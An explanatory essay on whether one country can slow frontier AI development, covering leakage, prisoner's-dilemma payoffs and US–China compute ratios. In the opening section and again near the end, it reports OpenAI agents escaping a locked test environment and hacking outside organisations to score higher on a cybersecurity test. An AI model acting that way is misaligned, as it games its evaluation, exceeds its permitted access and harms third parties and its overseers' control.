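# Can one country slow the development of AI?

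## What it means for one country to slow AI

A government can regulate the companies and machines that develop artificial intelligence (AI) on its own territory. But chips, software, trained models and skilled people cross borders, and a foreign company may take up work that a domestic one gives up. Some analysts therefore expect a country that slows down alone to fall behind and change little else. Others think the country with the leading companies could slow development everywhere, because other countries depend on what it makes. The debate is mostly about frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models at a given time.

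The question became practical in the summer of 2026. On 21 July OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the breach led OpenAI to pause its model training. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said afterwards that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

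A week later, employees of the frontier AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). More than 1,200 workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta had signed by the next day (Nolan, 2026), and Willison (2026) put the total at 1,324 by 2 August. The signatories included the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that a deliberate slowdown would need, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They wanted these tools because the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control. They said nobody was already slowing down because every company and every country is under heavy competitive pressure not to do so alone.

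Commentators disagree about how binding that pressure is. Connor Martin of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, thinks the companies see themselves in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side gains by pressing on whatever the other does, though both would prefer that both held back. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, he adds that the stock market also pushes them to press on. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving, in a comment quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier*, argues that the danger is now great enough to justify one lab stopping on its own, and that each lab that stops makes stopping easier for the others. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree, but was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Irving's argument is about labs, and it applies to countries only if governments respond to one another's restraint in the same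 way, which is far from obvious.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) called for a slower pace in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. By that evening Elon Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed him, according to Mok's (2026) hour-by-hour account, *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About*. President Trump dismissed the warnings as "negative forces". The Speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, worried that regulation would let China win, according to the AFP report in Geo News' *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). At the end of the month Google, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others signed a voluntary accord at the White House, with internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms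 as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. The United States, the country best placed to try slowing AI alone, had chosen not to for the time being.

### Halting, pausing and pacing

The terms "halt", "pause" and "pacing" are often confused. A halt stops development with no end date, and a pause stops it for a time. Pacing lets development continue below full speed, which is the rate it would reach if nobody held it back.

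Pacing should be judged against how fast AI would otherwise have progressed, rather than against the previous year, because many of its supporters expect AI to speed up enormously once AI systems do the research. A paced industry could move faster in 2027 than it did in 2026 and still be going slower than it would have without the policy. The policy writer Dean Ball, who signed the July letter, told critics that the slowdown he has in mind is temporary and would leave progress much faster than it is today. IFP, a Washington think tank, makes the same point in its report on the letter.

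IFP also complains, fairly, that "pacing" is vague enough to cover almost any policy. In its own version, government and industry would specify which kinds of automated AI research pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff from that research to safety work or to spreading existing capabilities.

In August Senator Bernie Sanders went further, writing to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to demand a pause. He quoted their companies' earlier promises to stop if they could not keep their systems safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) asks for a slowdown but rejects stopping or pausing as infeasible and undesirable. For a country acting alone, these options differ partly in how much of its lead over foreign rivals it would lose. It would lose some of that lead in a short pause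 and all of it in a long enough halt.

A second distinction is between development (the research and training that produce a model) and deployment (offering the model for use). A government can restrict either without the other. It can block public access to a chatbot while its developer trains a successor, or stop training and leave existing products on sale.

Within a company, it is harder to tell which work makes AI more capable. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) want to limit the compute that companies use for such work. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run models. The limit needs a definition that companies cannot escape by relabelling their work. The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does. Westover and Sheffield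 exclude some safety research and narrow product work, so that companies can still make their systems safer and outsiders can still use them. They acknowledge that the boundary is inexact, and in doubtful cases they would rather count harmless work than miss work that speeds AI up.

### What AI development needs, and who has it

A frontier AI developer needs chips, electricity, algorithms, data, model weights and people. A government can control some of these much more effectively than others.

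A chip is a physical object that sits in one building at a time, and somebody has to manufacture it, ship it and supply it with power. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Sites that large are hard to hide. Barnett (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes compute as a central lever for governments, which can require developers to report training runs above a certain size, and can monitor those runs or potentially ban them. However, developers can rent chips in another country over the internet, so a government may know where a chip is without knowing who is using it.

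Algorithms, data and weights can all be copied. Algorithms, meaning the methods for training and running models, spread through papers, code and conversation. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight models. Data is mostly files, and can include the outputs of a stronger model, which a rival may use to train its own (distillation).

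Researchers can't be duplicated, but they can emigrate and take their knowledge with them. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. If that trend continues, model weights and chips will supply part of what a country now gets from its researchers.

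Controlling chips may do less to slow AI if algorithms keep improving and spreading. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a result that takes 36 units of compute today would take 6 in a year and 1 the year after, so a fixed cap on chips would weaken quickly. But developers find better algorithms by running experiments, which use compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) therefore uses a model in which slower growth in compute also slows algorithmic progress. However, the model assumes there will be no runaway process in which AI improves its own software without more hardware, which is what the July signatories were worried about. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth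 in capability to algorithms, but still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

As of December 2026, companies in the United States build the strongest public models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead, and Meta and Musk's xAI (now SpaceXAI) also compete. Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are some months behind, though China has the best open-weight models. Developers elsewhere are further back. It isn't always clear which country a lab belongs to. Epoch AI's data lists Google's Gemini 3 Pro under the United Kingdom because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, but its parent company is American. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, so a rule that bound only those three companies would leave most of it available to others.

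### Three measures of a slowdown

A government that slows its own companies might want any of several results, and it needs to know which.

- **The home pace** is the speed at which developers inside the country improve their models.
- **The frontier pace** is the speed at which the world's best models improve, whoever builds them.
- **The availability date** is when a given capability becomes widely available, for example because someone publishes the weights of a model that has it.

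A government can most easily change the pace of AI development at home, but it needs access to the companies to monitor it. Anthropic has proposed reporting how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its AI agents and how it divides up its compute. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published their models' pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan points out that this loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. A company could therefore comply with a limit on pretraining loss and still produce a much more capable model.

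Outsiders rely on tests to measure the pace of frontier AI. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on an index of many benchmarks grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the two years before, with the change coming in April 2024. IFP reports that Anthropic's own benchmarking showed a further speed-up since then, with its Mythos models, while Epoch AI's showed none as of August 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, warn that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. They tested public models, so their results leave out any that companies keep for internal use. A government that slowed its labs by 10 or 20% might struggle to show that it had done so.

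A policy can succeed on one measure and fail on another. Suppose country A's best lab is on course to build a model in January that can break into well-defended computer networks. Country B's best lab, working independently, will build one in October and publish the weights in December. If A pauses all development for six months, its own progress stops for that time, and the world's first such model arrives in July instead of January, so the frontier slows too. But anyone who wants the capability can still download it in December. If A pauses for a full year instead, the first model comes from B in October. The twelve-month pause then delays the first model by only nine months, and A loses its lead to B.

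If B's lab had been learning from A's models, however, it would fall behind schedule during the pause and the December date would slip. Which measure should count depends on what the policy is meant to prevent. Somebody worried about losing control of the most advanced systems will look at the frontier pace, while somebody worried about criminals using AI will care more about the availability date. A could delay that date without slowing its own development by forbidding its labs to publish weights, which would help as long as nobody else published an equivalent model.

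### Leakage

Climate policy has a name for this problem. If one country taxes carbon, a steelworks may close there and a competitor abroad may expand, so that some of the emissions come back under another flag. Economists call the share that comes back leakage. For AI it is the share of the development given up in one country that reappears in others:

L = extra development abroad ÷ development forgone at home

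The net effect on the world follows directly:

net reduction = development forgone at home × (1 − L)

Suppose one country does 75 of the world's 100 units of AI development and other countries do 25. The leading country then cuts its development by 30 units, to 45. If L, the share of the cut that developers abroad make up, is 0.2, they add 6 units (0.2 × 30) and the world total falls by 24. If L is 1, they add 30 and the total doesn't fall at all. L can also be negative, because a cut by the leader also slows foreign developers who depended on it for models to learn from or methods to copy. If L is −0.3, they lose 9 units and the world total falls by 39, which is more than the leader's own cut.

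| L | Development abroad (25 before) | World total (100 before) | Net reduction | Leader's share (75% before) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 31 | 76 | 24 | 59% |
| 1 | 55 | 100 | 0 | 45% |
| −0.3 | 16 | 61 | 39 | 74% |

National security officials worry about the last column. With full leakage, the leader ends up smaller than the rest of the world combined and has not slowed AI at all. With negative leakage, it keeps nearly all of its relative position. L can also exceed 1 if a rival sees an opportunity and invests more than the leader gave up. If L were 1.2, the world total would rise by 6.

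The formula is a simplification. Compute is the obvious unit, but a unit of compute produces less progress in a lab with poor methods than in one with good methods. L will also change over time, because a foreign company can hire a laid-off researcher within a week but needs months or years to build data centres. Finally, the formula gives a total, while the pace of the frontier depends on the leading lab, so a large fall in the total could delay the frontier only slightly.

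Nobody has measured L for AI, and the disagreement over whether one country can slow AI alone is largely about what its value would be. People who think an open economy cannot do it expect L to be close to 1, while those who think the leading country could do it expect a low or negative value. Those who say that only the United States and China together could manage it expect high leakage if either acts alone and much less if both act, since few other countries could take up the work. The argument about China's state-directed system is partly about the other number in the formula, which is how much development a government can get its own companies to give up.

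## The case that an open economy cannot halt AI alone

In an open economy, companies choose what to develop, investors can send their money abroad, and researchers can follow it. The argument that such a country cannot halt AI alone, which implies leakage close to 1, has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Companies in open markets compete, and capital moves. When one company stops, its investors, customers and staff can go to another.
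2. The knowledge behind frontier models spreads, so companies elsewhere can take over the work.
3. Rival states will not stop their own companies.
4. Falling behind in AI is costly, both economically and militarily.
5. So restraint by one country moves AI development abroad without reducing it.

Amodei made the fullest version of this case in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay he published in January 2026, eight months before he called for a slower pace. He described stopping AI, or even substantially slowing it, as "fundamentally untenable". He wrote that the formula for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from data and raw computation. If one company did not build it, others would do so "nearly as fast". If every company in the democratic world stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, and he could not see how anyone would persuade them to stop when the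 technology is so valuable and nobody can enforce a deal. By this reasoning, one country acting alone would have even less chance of success than a coalition of democracies.

American officials mainly stress the danger of falling behind. In May 2025 Vice President JD Vance worried that a pause for safety could leave Americans "all enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I.", meaning AI under the control of the People's Republic of China. The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) quote him in order to disagree in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*. In June 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China getting ahead the biggest risk on AI (Seth, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). OpenAI's disclosure in July that its agents had escaped a test does not seem to have changed his ranking. In September he said that "nothing else would matter" if China pulled away on AI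 (ChinaTechNews.com, *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026).

Speaker Johnson warned on CNN that "China will overlap us" if the government starts to regulate (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). President Trump told reporters in Ireland, "Whoever wins with AI, wins" (Information Age, 2026, *Trump doubles down on AI amid calls for slowdown*).

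Bessent has also offered evidence that knowledge spreads. He told Congress that Chinese firms distil American closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, and he urged American companies to respond by developing more open-source AI (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). American open models might win users abroad, but Chinese firms could download them too, so his remedy could speed up the spread he objected to.

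The argument is missing a step, because rivals could keep going without taking over the abandoned work. In the earlier example, the leading country does 75 of the world's 100 units of AI development. If it halts completely and developers elsewhere keep working at the same pace, they still do 25 units, so L is 0 and the world does a quarter as much as before. For L to reach 1, they would have to quadruple their work to 100 units, and find the chips, electricity, money and staff to do it. AI development continues in both cases, but it would probably be much slower with L at 0. The premises therefore make a good case that one country cannot halt AI for ever, but a much weaker case that it cannot slow AI down.

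Amodei's point about the simple formula also complicates his argument. If powerful AI depends mostly on data and computation, whoever controls the computation has some control over AI. He partly accepted this. He wrote that democracies could deny chips and chipmaking equipment to autocracies for a few years and "spend" the extra time on building AI more carefully. He expected only "a slight moderation" from this, and wanted democracies to stay comfortably ahead throughout.

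### "Cannot", "should not" and "will not"

People on this side of the debate often conflate three claims: that one country cannot slow AI, that it should not because of the harm this would do, and that it will not because of politics. Each could be true without the others. A slowdown might work but do more harm than good, or it might be well worth doing but Congress might never approve it.

Amodei's essay contains all three points. He wrote that others would build AI nearly as fast, which concerns what a country can do. He also saw "genuine tension" between taking time to build AI safely and keeping democracies ahead of authoritarian states, which concerns what a country would give up by halting. And he blamed the trillions of dollars a year at stake for the failure of even simple measures in Washington, which concerns politics. Showing that foreign companies could not take up the work would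 answer only the first point.

Johnson told reporters that the country could not have a moratorium on AI because it would "lose our edge to China", with serious consequences for national security. He said "cannot" but seems to have meant "should not". In the same remarks, reported in Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he said that companies could slow down voluntarily. This is hard to reconcile with his worry about China, because the country would lose the same edge if the leading American companies all did so, although they could speed up again sooner than Congress could repeal a law.

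Trump's position is different because he denies the danger that a slowdown is meant to reduce. He called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" and said that China was the only one happy about a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). If he is right, there is no reason to slow down even if it would work.

Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*, report that the Trump administration flatly rejected the industry's calls for a slower pace. One administration's decision is weak evidence of what governments in open economies will generally do. Other elected officials in the same open economy were already acting to restrict the industry. State lawmakers were introducing restrictions on data centres at a record pace in 2026, and Pennsylvania's governor, Josh Shapiro, ordered developers who want state permits to make binding commitments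 on energy costs and environmental protection. Communities pushed for such rules because of electricity bills, water use and noise rather than fear of AI, but the rules could still slow construction.

### A game with two countries

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps to test the argument. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to race or to hold back, with these invented values:

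- A country that races while the other holds back gains a lead worth 5, and the country behind loses 5. If both make the same choice, neither gains a lead.
- If anybody loses control of a powerful AI system, both countries lose 100.
- The chance of that is zero if both hold back, 1% if one races and 2% if both do.

A 1% chance of losing 100 is an expected loss of 1. So if A races alone, A gets 5 − 1 = 4 and B gets −5 − 1 = −6. If both race, each gets −2.

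If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −6 by holding back. A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get −2 each, when they could have got 0 each by holding back together. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that Martin saw among the AI companies, but between countries.

Now suppose AI is harder to control, so the chance of disaster is 8% if one country races and 10% if both do. The value of a lead stays the same.

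| Choices | Payoffs to A, B (1% or 2% chance) | Payoffs to A, B (8% or 10% chance) |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A races, B holds back | 4, −6 | −3, −13 |
| A holds back, B races | −6, 4 | −13, −3 |
| Both race | −2, −2 | −10, −10 |

At the higher risk, if B holds back, A gets 0 by holding back too and −3 by racing, so mutual restraint is now stable. But if B races, A gets −10 by racing too and −13 by holding back, so mutual racing is also stable, and A would be worse off stopping alone. Each country will hold back if it is confident that the other will, and race if it isn't.

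The general conditions are short. Let v be the value of a lead (and the cost of being behind), d₁ the expected loss to each country when one races, and d₂ the expected loss when both do:

mutual restraint is stable if d₁ > v

lone restraint pays if d₂ − d₁ > v

Fear of AI alone can satisfy the condition for mutual restraint, but a country gains by stopping alone only if that makes it much safer. In the example, A's stopping cuts the chance of disaster only from 10% to 8%, because B is still racing. When leakage is high, B takes up most of the work that A abandons, so A gives up its lead and remains in nearly as much danger. But suppose the chance with both racing were 15%, and A could cut it to 8% by stopping. If B raced, A would then get −13 by stopping and −15 by racing, so A should stop whatever it expects B to do. The same is true for B, so both would hold back without an agreement.

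With risks of 8% and 10%, mutual restraint also requires each government to believe in the danger and to know that the other believes in it. In mid-September 2026, neither government spoke as if it believed in the danger. Trump was calling it a hoax, while China's Foreign Ministry objected to the American companies' calls to slow down and warned against "fear-mongering", as Curi and Caputo report. But Bessent told them that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China, so the officials may have been more worried than their public statements suggested.

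Real governments also choose more than once. A country could hold back for a few months, watch what its rival did and change course. It would lose much less that way than by making the single irrevocable choice in the game. But it would have to be able to see what the rival was doing, and Amodei doubted that anybody could enforce a bargain.

### Whether there is a race to lose

Arbel and Tokson dispute the premise that falling behind in AI harms a country. They argue that competition in AI, unlike a race, has no finish line. The space race ended when someone stood on the Moon, but countries will go on building up military AI. Historically, new weapons have given a temporary advantage and then spread to other states that could build them. To win for good, a country would have to use its lead to conquer or permanently disable its rival, and Arbel and Tokson think politicians who want this should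 say so. They also think a lasting commercial lead is unlikely, because AI products have few network effects (a service becoming more useful as more people join it) and customers can switch between models.

If they are right, v is small. Suppose a lead is worth 0.5 instead of 5, with the original risks of 1% and 2%. If B holds back, A gets −0.5 by racing and 0 by holding back. If B races, A gets −2 by racing and −1.5 by holding back. So A does better by holding back whatever B does, even if there is no agreement and A has no great fear of AI.

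The main difficulty for Arbel and Tokson's view is AI that improves itself, because a small lead could then grow quickly and the country behind might never catch up. They reply that technologies usually run into diminishing returns, that hardware and electricity would limit the process, and that rivals would catch up once their own systems began to improve themselves. They may be right, but even a temporary lead might do lasting damage. A government whose rival is six months ahead at breaking into computer networks has reason to worry about those six months. Arbel and Tokson themselves warn that a state might strike first if it expected its rival to get a superweapon, so they accept that fear of falling behind could have terrible effects even where a lead would not last.

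Arbel and Tokson make a better point about the spread of knowledge, arguing that the leader's progress helps its rivals advance. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model that works through a problem at length before answering. The company disclosed little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, and competitors turned their efforts towards it. DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, four months later. If the leader paused, its rivals would have fewer proven ideas to pursue, which is one way L could fall below zero. The usual argument also assumes that knowledge spreads, but concludes that rivals can replace whatever the leader gives up. The spread of knowledge could therefore support either side, depending on whether rivals' ability to replace the leader's work outweighs their need for somebody to follow.

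Arbel and Tokson also argue that talk of a race can help to create one. Each country sees the other's investment as a threat and invests more in response, which leaves both less secure. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. In the game, this matters most at the higher risk, where each country's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do, and a government that keeps announcing a race gives its rival good reason to expect one.

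### Who promotes the race, and who can use the argument

Some of the people who talked up the race stood to gain from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in spring 2026, traces how technology companies used China to argue for government contracts and lighter regulation. In 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in public money to keep up. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. One official later concluded that "it was just being used as a sales pitch". In 2024 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website against SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests before the release of powerful models. The site warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI".

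Transformer discloses its own interests. Its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that works on global catastrophic risks. Under its earlier name, Open Philanthropy, the foundation funded two research groups that helped shape the Biden administration's policy of restricting China's access to chips.

A self-interested argument can still be sound, and the companies' interests no longer explain who makes this one. By September 2026, Altman was writing that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", while Trump kept invoking China without Altman's support. Trump did have the support of Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells AI chips.

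Transformer's reporting on China matters more than the lobbying. China's main plan for AI, the AI+ Initiative, focuses on using AI across industry and does not mention AGI. The government also has not pooled the country's computing power, as a national push for AGI would require. If China is not trying to build AGI, it has less reason to take over the Americans' work when they stop. But the heads of several Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, say they want to build it, and a company can get a long way without a national plan by following what the leader has shown to be possible.

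The argument also applies equally to every country. A Chinese official could make it with the countries' names swapped, and would then have the same reason never to stop. None of its premises depends on how dangerous AI is, so anyone who relies on them alone has as much reason to continue at a 50% risk of disaster as at 1%. Its defenders can fairly reply that an argument may be true for both sides at once. In the low-risk version of the game, A and B each have good reason to race, and both lose by racing. But this supports an agreement between them much better than it supports racing.

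The argument is more convincing for some countries than for others. If a country doing 2% of the world's AI development stopped, everyone else could replace its work by growing about 2%. To replace the leader in the earlier example, they would have to quadruple their output. The argument is weakest for the United States, even though American officials rely on it. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, thinks that a slowdown at the frontier "ought not to be too hard". He told Information Age that only about half a dozen companies have the resources to push the frontier forward. Most of them are American, although Walsh was also counting on the Chinese Communist Party to see its own interest in keeping AI under control.

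### The premises that are matters of fact

How much danger a country should accept to avoid living in a rival's shadow is partly a question of values. The rest of the argument depends on facts that people can investigate:

- **Competition and capital.** Do investors and researchers move abroad when a government restrains their industry, and do companies there have the chips and electricity to put them to work?
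- **The spread of knowledge.** How long do foreign developers take to match a frontier model, and would they take longer if the leader stopped giving them models to learn from?
- **Rival states.** What is the Chinese government trying to build, and has it ever held back its own companies at some cost to their progress?
- **The cost of falling behind.** How long does a lead in AI last, and what can a country do with it in that time?

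## The case that the leading country can slow AI by itself

American officials and company heads often complain that Chinese labs copy American models. They also warn that China will overtake the United States if American labs slow down. *America First*, an essay from August 2026, points out that these two claims are hard to reconcile. If Chinese labs depend on American models for their progress, they will have less to learn from when those models improve more slowly. The United States might then slow AI everywhere without a treaty.

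In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States has so much more compute than China that its labs could run below full speed and still keep their lead. Unlike the argument about copying, which implies negative leakage, this one could hold even if Chinese labs carried on as before.

### Followers who learn from the leader

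*America First* starts from a simplified picture of the industry in which American labs do the research that advances the frontier, and Chinese labs distil the resulting models and publish open-weight versions some months later. Such a Chinese lab may be racing to keep up, but it might not be able to advance the frontier itself if public American models stopped improving.

The essay describes this argument as speculation with little data behind it. The evidence is mostly a few posts on X, prompted by Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot. Chinese labs also do more than copy, since they have invented several techniques that American labs now use. The essay suggests measuring how much of each foreign release derives from the public capabilities of American models. If the share is large, American action alone might work nearly as well as global action, and much sooner.

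*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, argues that if American labs slowed down, Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil, and also worse models and algorithms to steal. It also argues that the US government could require a slowdown today with almost no preparation, though preparation would reduce its downsides and make it more effective.

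The blog post *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* estimates that China is about six months behind the American frontier, and probably 8–10 months behind Anthropic's Mythos models because its data centres have grown more slowly. If American labs stopped altogether, Chinese labs could no longer distil new American models or watch which algorithms worked. The post's rough guess is that they would then need 10–14 months to reach the point where the Americans stopped.

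A complete halt would use up the American lead in about a year. If the gap is six months, Chinese labs would be moving at roughly half their usual speed during that year. If it is 8–10 months, they would lose only two to four months. These are one person's guesses, but they suggest that dependence is a better argument for slowing down than for stopping. A leader that keeps moving slowly might stay in front for a long time, but even a slow follower will eventually catch a leader that stops.

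The effect also depends on whether the American labs slow releases or development. *America First* suggests that they could release new capabilities more slowly without slowing internal work much, which would preserve their lead. This would push back the availability date, because foreign labs would have less to copy. It would do little to slow the frontier, because the most capable models would still exist inside the companies. The OpenAI agents that broke out in July came from a test environment, not from a product on sale. Anybody worried about losing control of such systems needs development to slow down.

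### A lead in compute

Parrack assumes that pacing AI development is good for safety, and asks whether the United States has enough of a lead to do it. Pacing could mean, for example, that labs accept a cap on the compute they use for frontier research while still offering AI to customers. Parrack thinks the American lead in compute is worth several years and matters more than its lead of a few months in research.

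The analysis estimates that the United States has about 9 times as much compute as China. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts the ratio at roughly 7 to 1. The gap between individual labs is smaller, with a leading American lab having about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart.

Extra compute speeds up research because a lab can run more experiments at once and employ more AI researchers. But some experiments have to wait for the results of others, so doubling the compute does not double the speed. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times the compute does research about 1.9 times as fast, provided that the two labs' models are equally capable. If speed grows as a fixed power of compute, these two numbers give the exponent:

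speed ratio = (compute ratio)^α

α = ln 1.9 ÷ ln 3.5 ≈ 0.51

So speed grows roughly with the square root of compute, and a lab needs four times the compute to go twice as fast.

Suppose an American lab with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese rival limits its research to twice what the rival uses. That research takes 57% of the lab's compute (2 ÷ 3.5), leaving 43% for safety, security or customers. The lab still progresses about 1.4 times as fast as the rival.

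| Share of its compute the US lab uses for research | Research compute, relative to rival | Speed, relative to rival | Speed, relative to its own maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.5 | 1.9 | 100% |
| 57% | 2 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 29% | 1 | 1 | 53% |

The lab slows down by only a quarter when it gives up 43% of its research compute. It can therefore give up much of its compute and keep its lead, but this also makes a cap on compute a weak way to slow it down. The lab could slow by almost half before it was moving only as fast as its rival.

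Some supporters of pacing want more than that. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies shift compute from capabilities research to serving customers and safety. They estimate that a 15% cap on such research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, when AI systems improve AI at a runaway pace, by about a year. They think a year would probably not be enough to prevent a disaster, and want governments to use it to set up something more durable.

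In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research before the cap. If an American lab cut that share to 15% while its Chinese rival stayed at 64%, the American lab would have about 0.8 times the rival's research compute and would progress about 0.9 times as fast. That slowdown would therefore erase the American lab's whole advantage. Both the 64% and the exponent are rough, but the American lead seems large enough to allow a moderate slowdown but too small to allow a drastic one.

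Parrack also compares how much AI each country could put to work, giving China 1 unit of compute and the United States 9. If China put half of its compute into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 8.5 units left for deployment and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. With equally good models, the United States could run far more AI workers across its economy and armed forces, including several AI defenders for every AI attacker. This part of the case depends on the two countries' models being about equally good, though not on the exponent, and nobody knows how many weaker systems it takes to stop a better one.

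Parrack thinks pacing might not slow development at all. Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, took over a German software wiki to use as a message board, and got into a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI lost weeks to months to failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release. A steadier pace might have avoided some of this. But if pacing doesn't slow development, this point supports careful engineering more than it supports a slowdown.

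### The price of safety rules

The blogger Scott Alexander made an earlier version of the compute argument in a late 2025 Astral Codex Ten post, *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He started from a tenfold American advantage in compute and asked how much of it safety laws would erase.

The laws he had in mind, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, focus on the largest companies and cover publishing safety policies, protecting whistleblowers, and testing whether models could help cause mass casualties. Two nonprofits, METR and Apollo Research, already ran similar tests on budgets that he put at $5 million and $15 million a year. He allowed $25 million for a company to do the same, compared with $25–75 billion to train a model such as GPT-6, so the tests would add at most a thousandth to the cost.

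People at AI labs told him that delay, complexity and staff would bring the total closer to 1%. He added another 1% for outside audits and a way to check where chips are, which safety advocates were likely to ask for next. With the resulting 2% burden, a country that could otherwise train a model 10 times the size of its rival's could still train one about 9.8 times the size (10 ÷ 1.02).

Alexander compares this with the effect of chip exports. He cites IFP's projection for 2026, in which the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China with no chip smuggling and 10 times as much with smuggling at its usual rate. Large direct sales to China would cut that to about twice as much. He harshly criticizes people who oppose safety rules for fear of China while supporting the chip sales, and on these figures his criticism is reasonable.

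His estimate is good evidence against the view that any safety law will give China the lead. It has little bearing on a real slowdown, because a rule that adds only 2% to the cost of training also leaves the pace of AI almost unchanged. Giving up 43% of a lab's research compute is a much larger sacrifice. The cheap rules could still help protect the lead. SB 53 makes companies report how they secure unreleased model weights, and tracking the location of chips would make smuggling harder.

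### How the lead could fail

Parrack considers three objections to the compute argument: that China might pool its compute when the United States could not, that export controls might fail, and that the United States might lose its lead by accident.

The first is more serious than the ratio of 9 to 1 makes it look. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a US think tank, argues that national totals of compute matter less than whether China can concentrate enough of it in one lab. It estimates that China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs of the time, which used about 100,000. On current trends, a frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to match.

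If China pooled all its chips in a single lab, a rough calculation suggests that lab could be about the size of a leading American one, which would eliminate the American advantage in research speed. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, an average of 7–10% each. If the United States has nine times China's compute, China has at most 10% of the world's.

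Pooling all its compute would hurt China badly, because it would have no chips left to run its models for anyone. If it pooled half, a leading American lab would still have at least 1.4 times as much compute, but a lab that had capped its research at 57% would have lost most or all of that margin. The United States could respond by raising the cap or by pooling compute itself, though competing companies would find pooling difficult. The cap would have to be based on the largest Chinese effort rather than the typical Chinese lab, and American officials would need to notice the pooling in time.

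If export controls failed, the compute argument would fail too. Suppose the national advantage fell from 9 times to the 2 times in Alexander's comparison, and the advantage between labs fell in proportion, from 3.5 times to 0.78 times (3.5 × 2 ÷ 9). An American lab would then have less compute than its rival and would be slower even at full speed. IFP's projection is for chips added in one year, so the advantage in total compute would take longer to fall that far. AI Frontiers' *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* finds that current controls do not protect America's relative advantage. But the risk of losing the lead this way is a better argument against selling the chips than against pacing, because the sales would destroy the lead with or without pacing.

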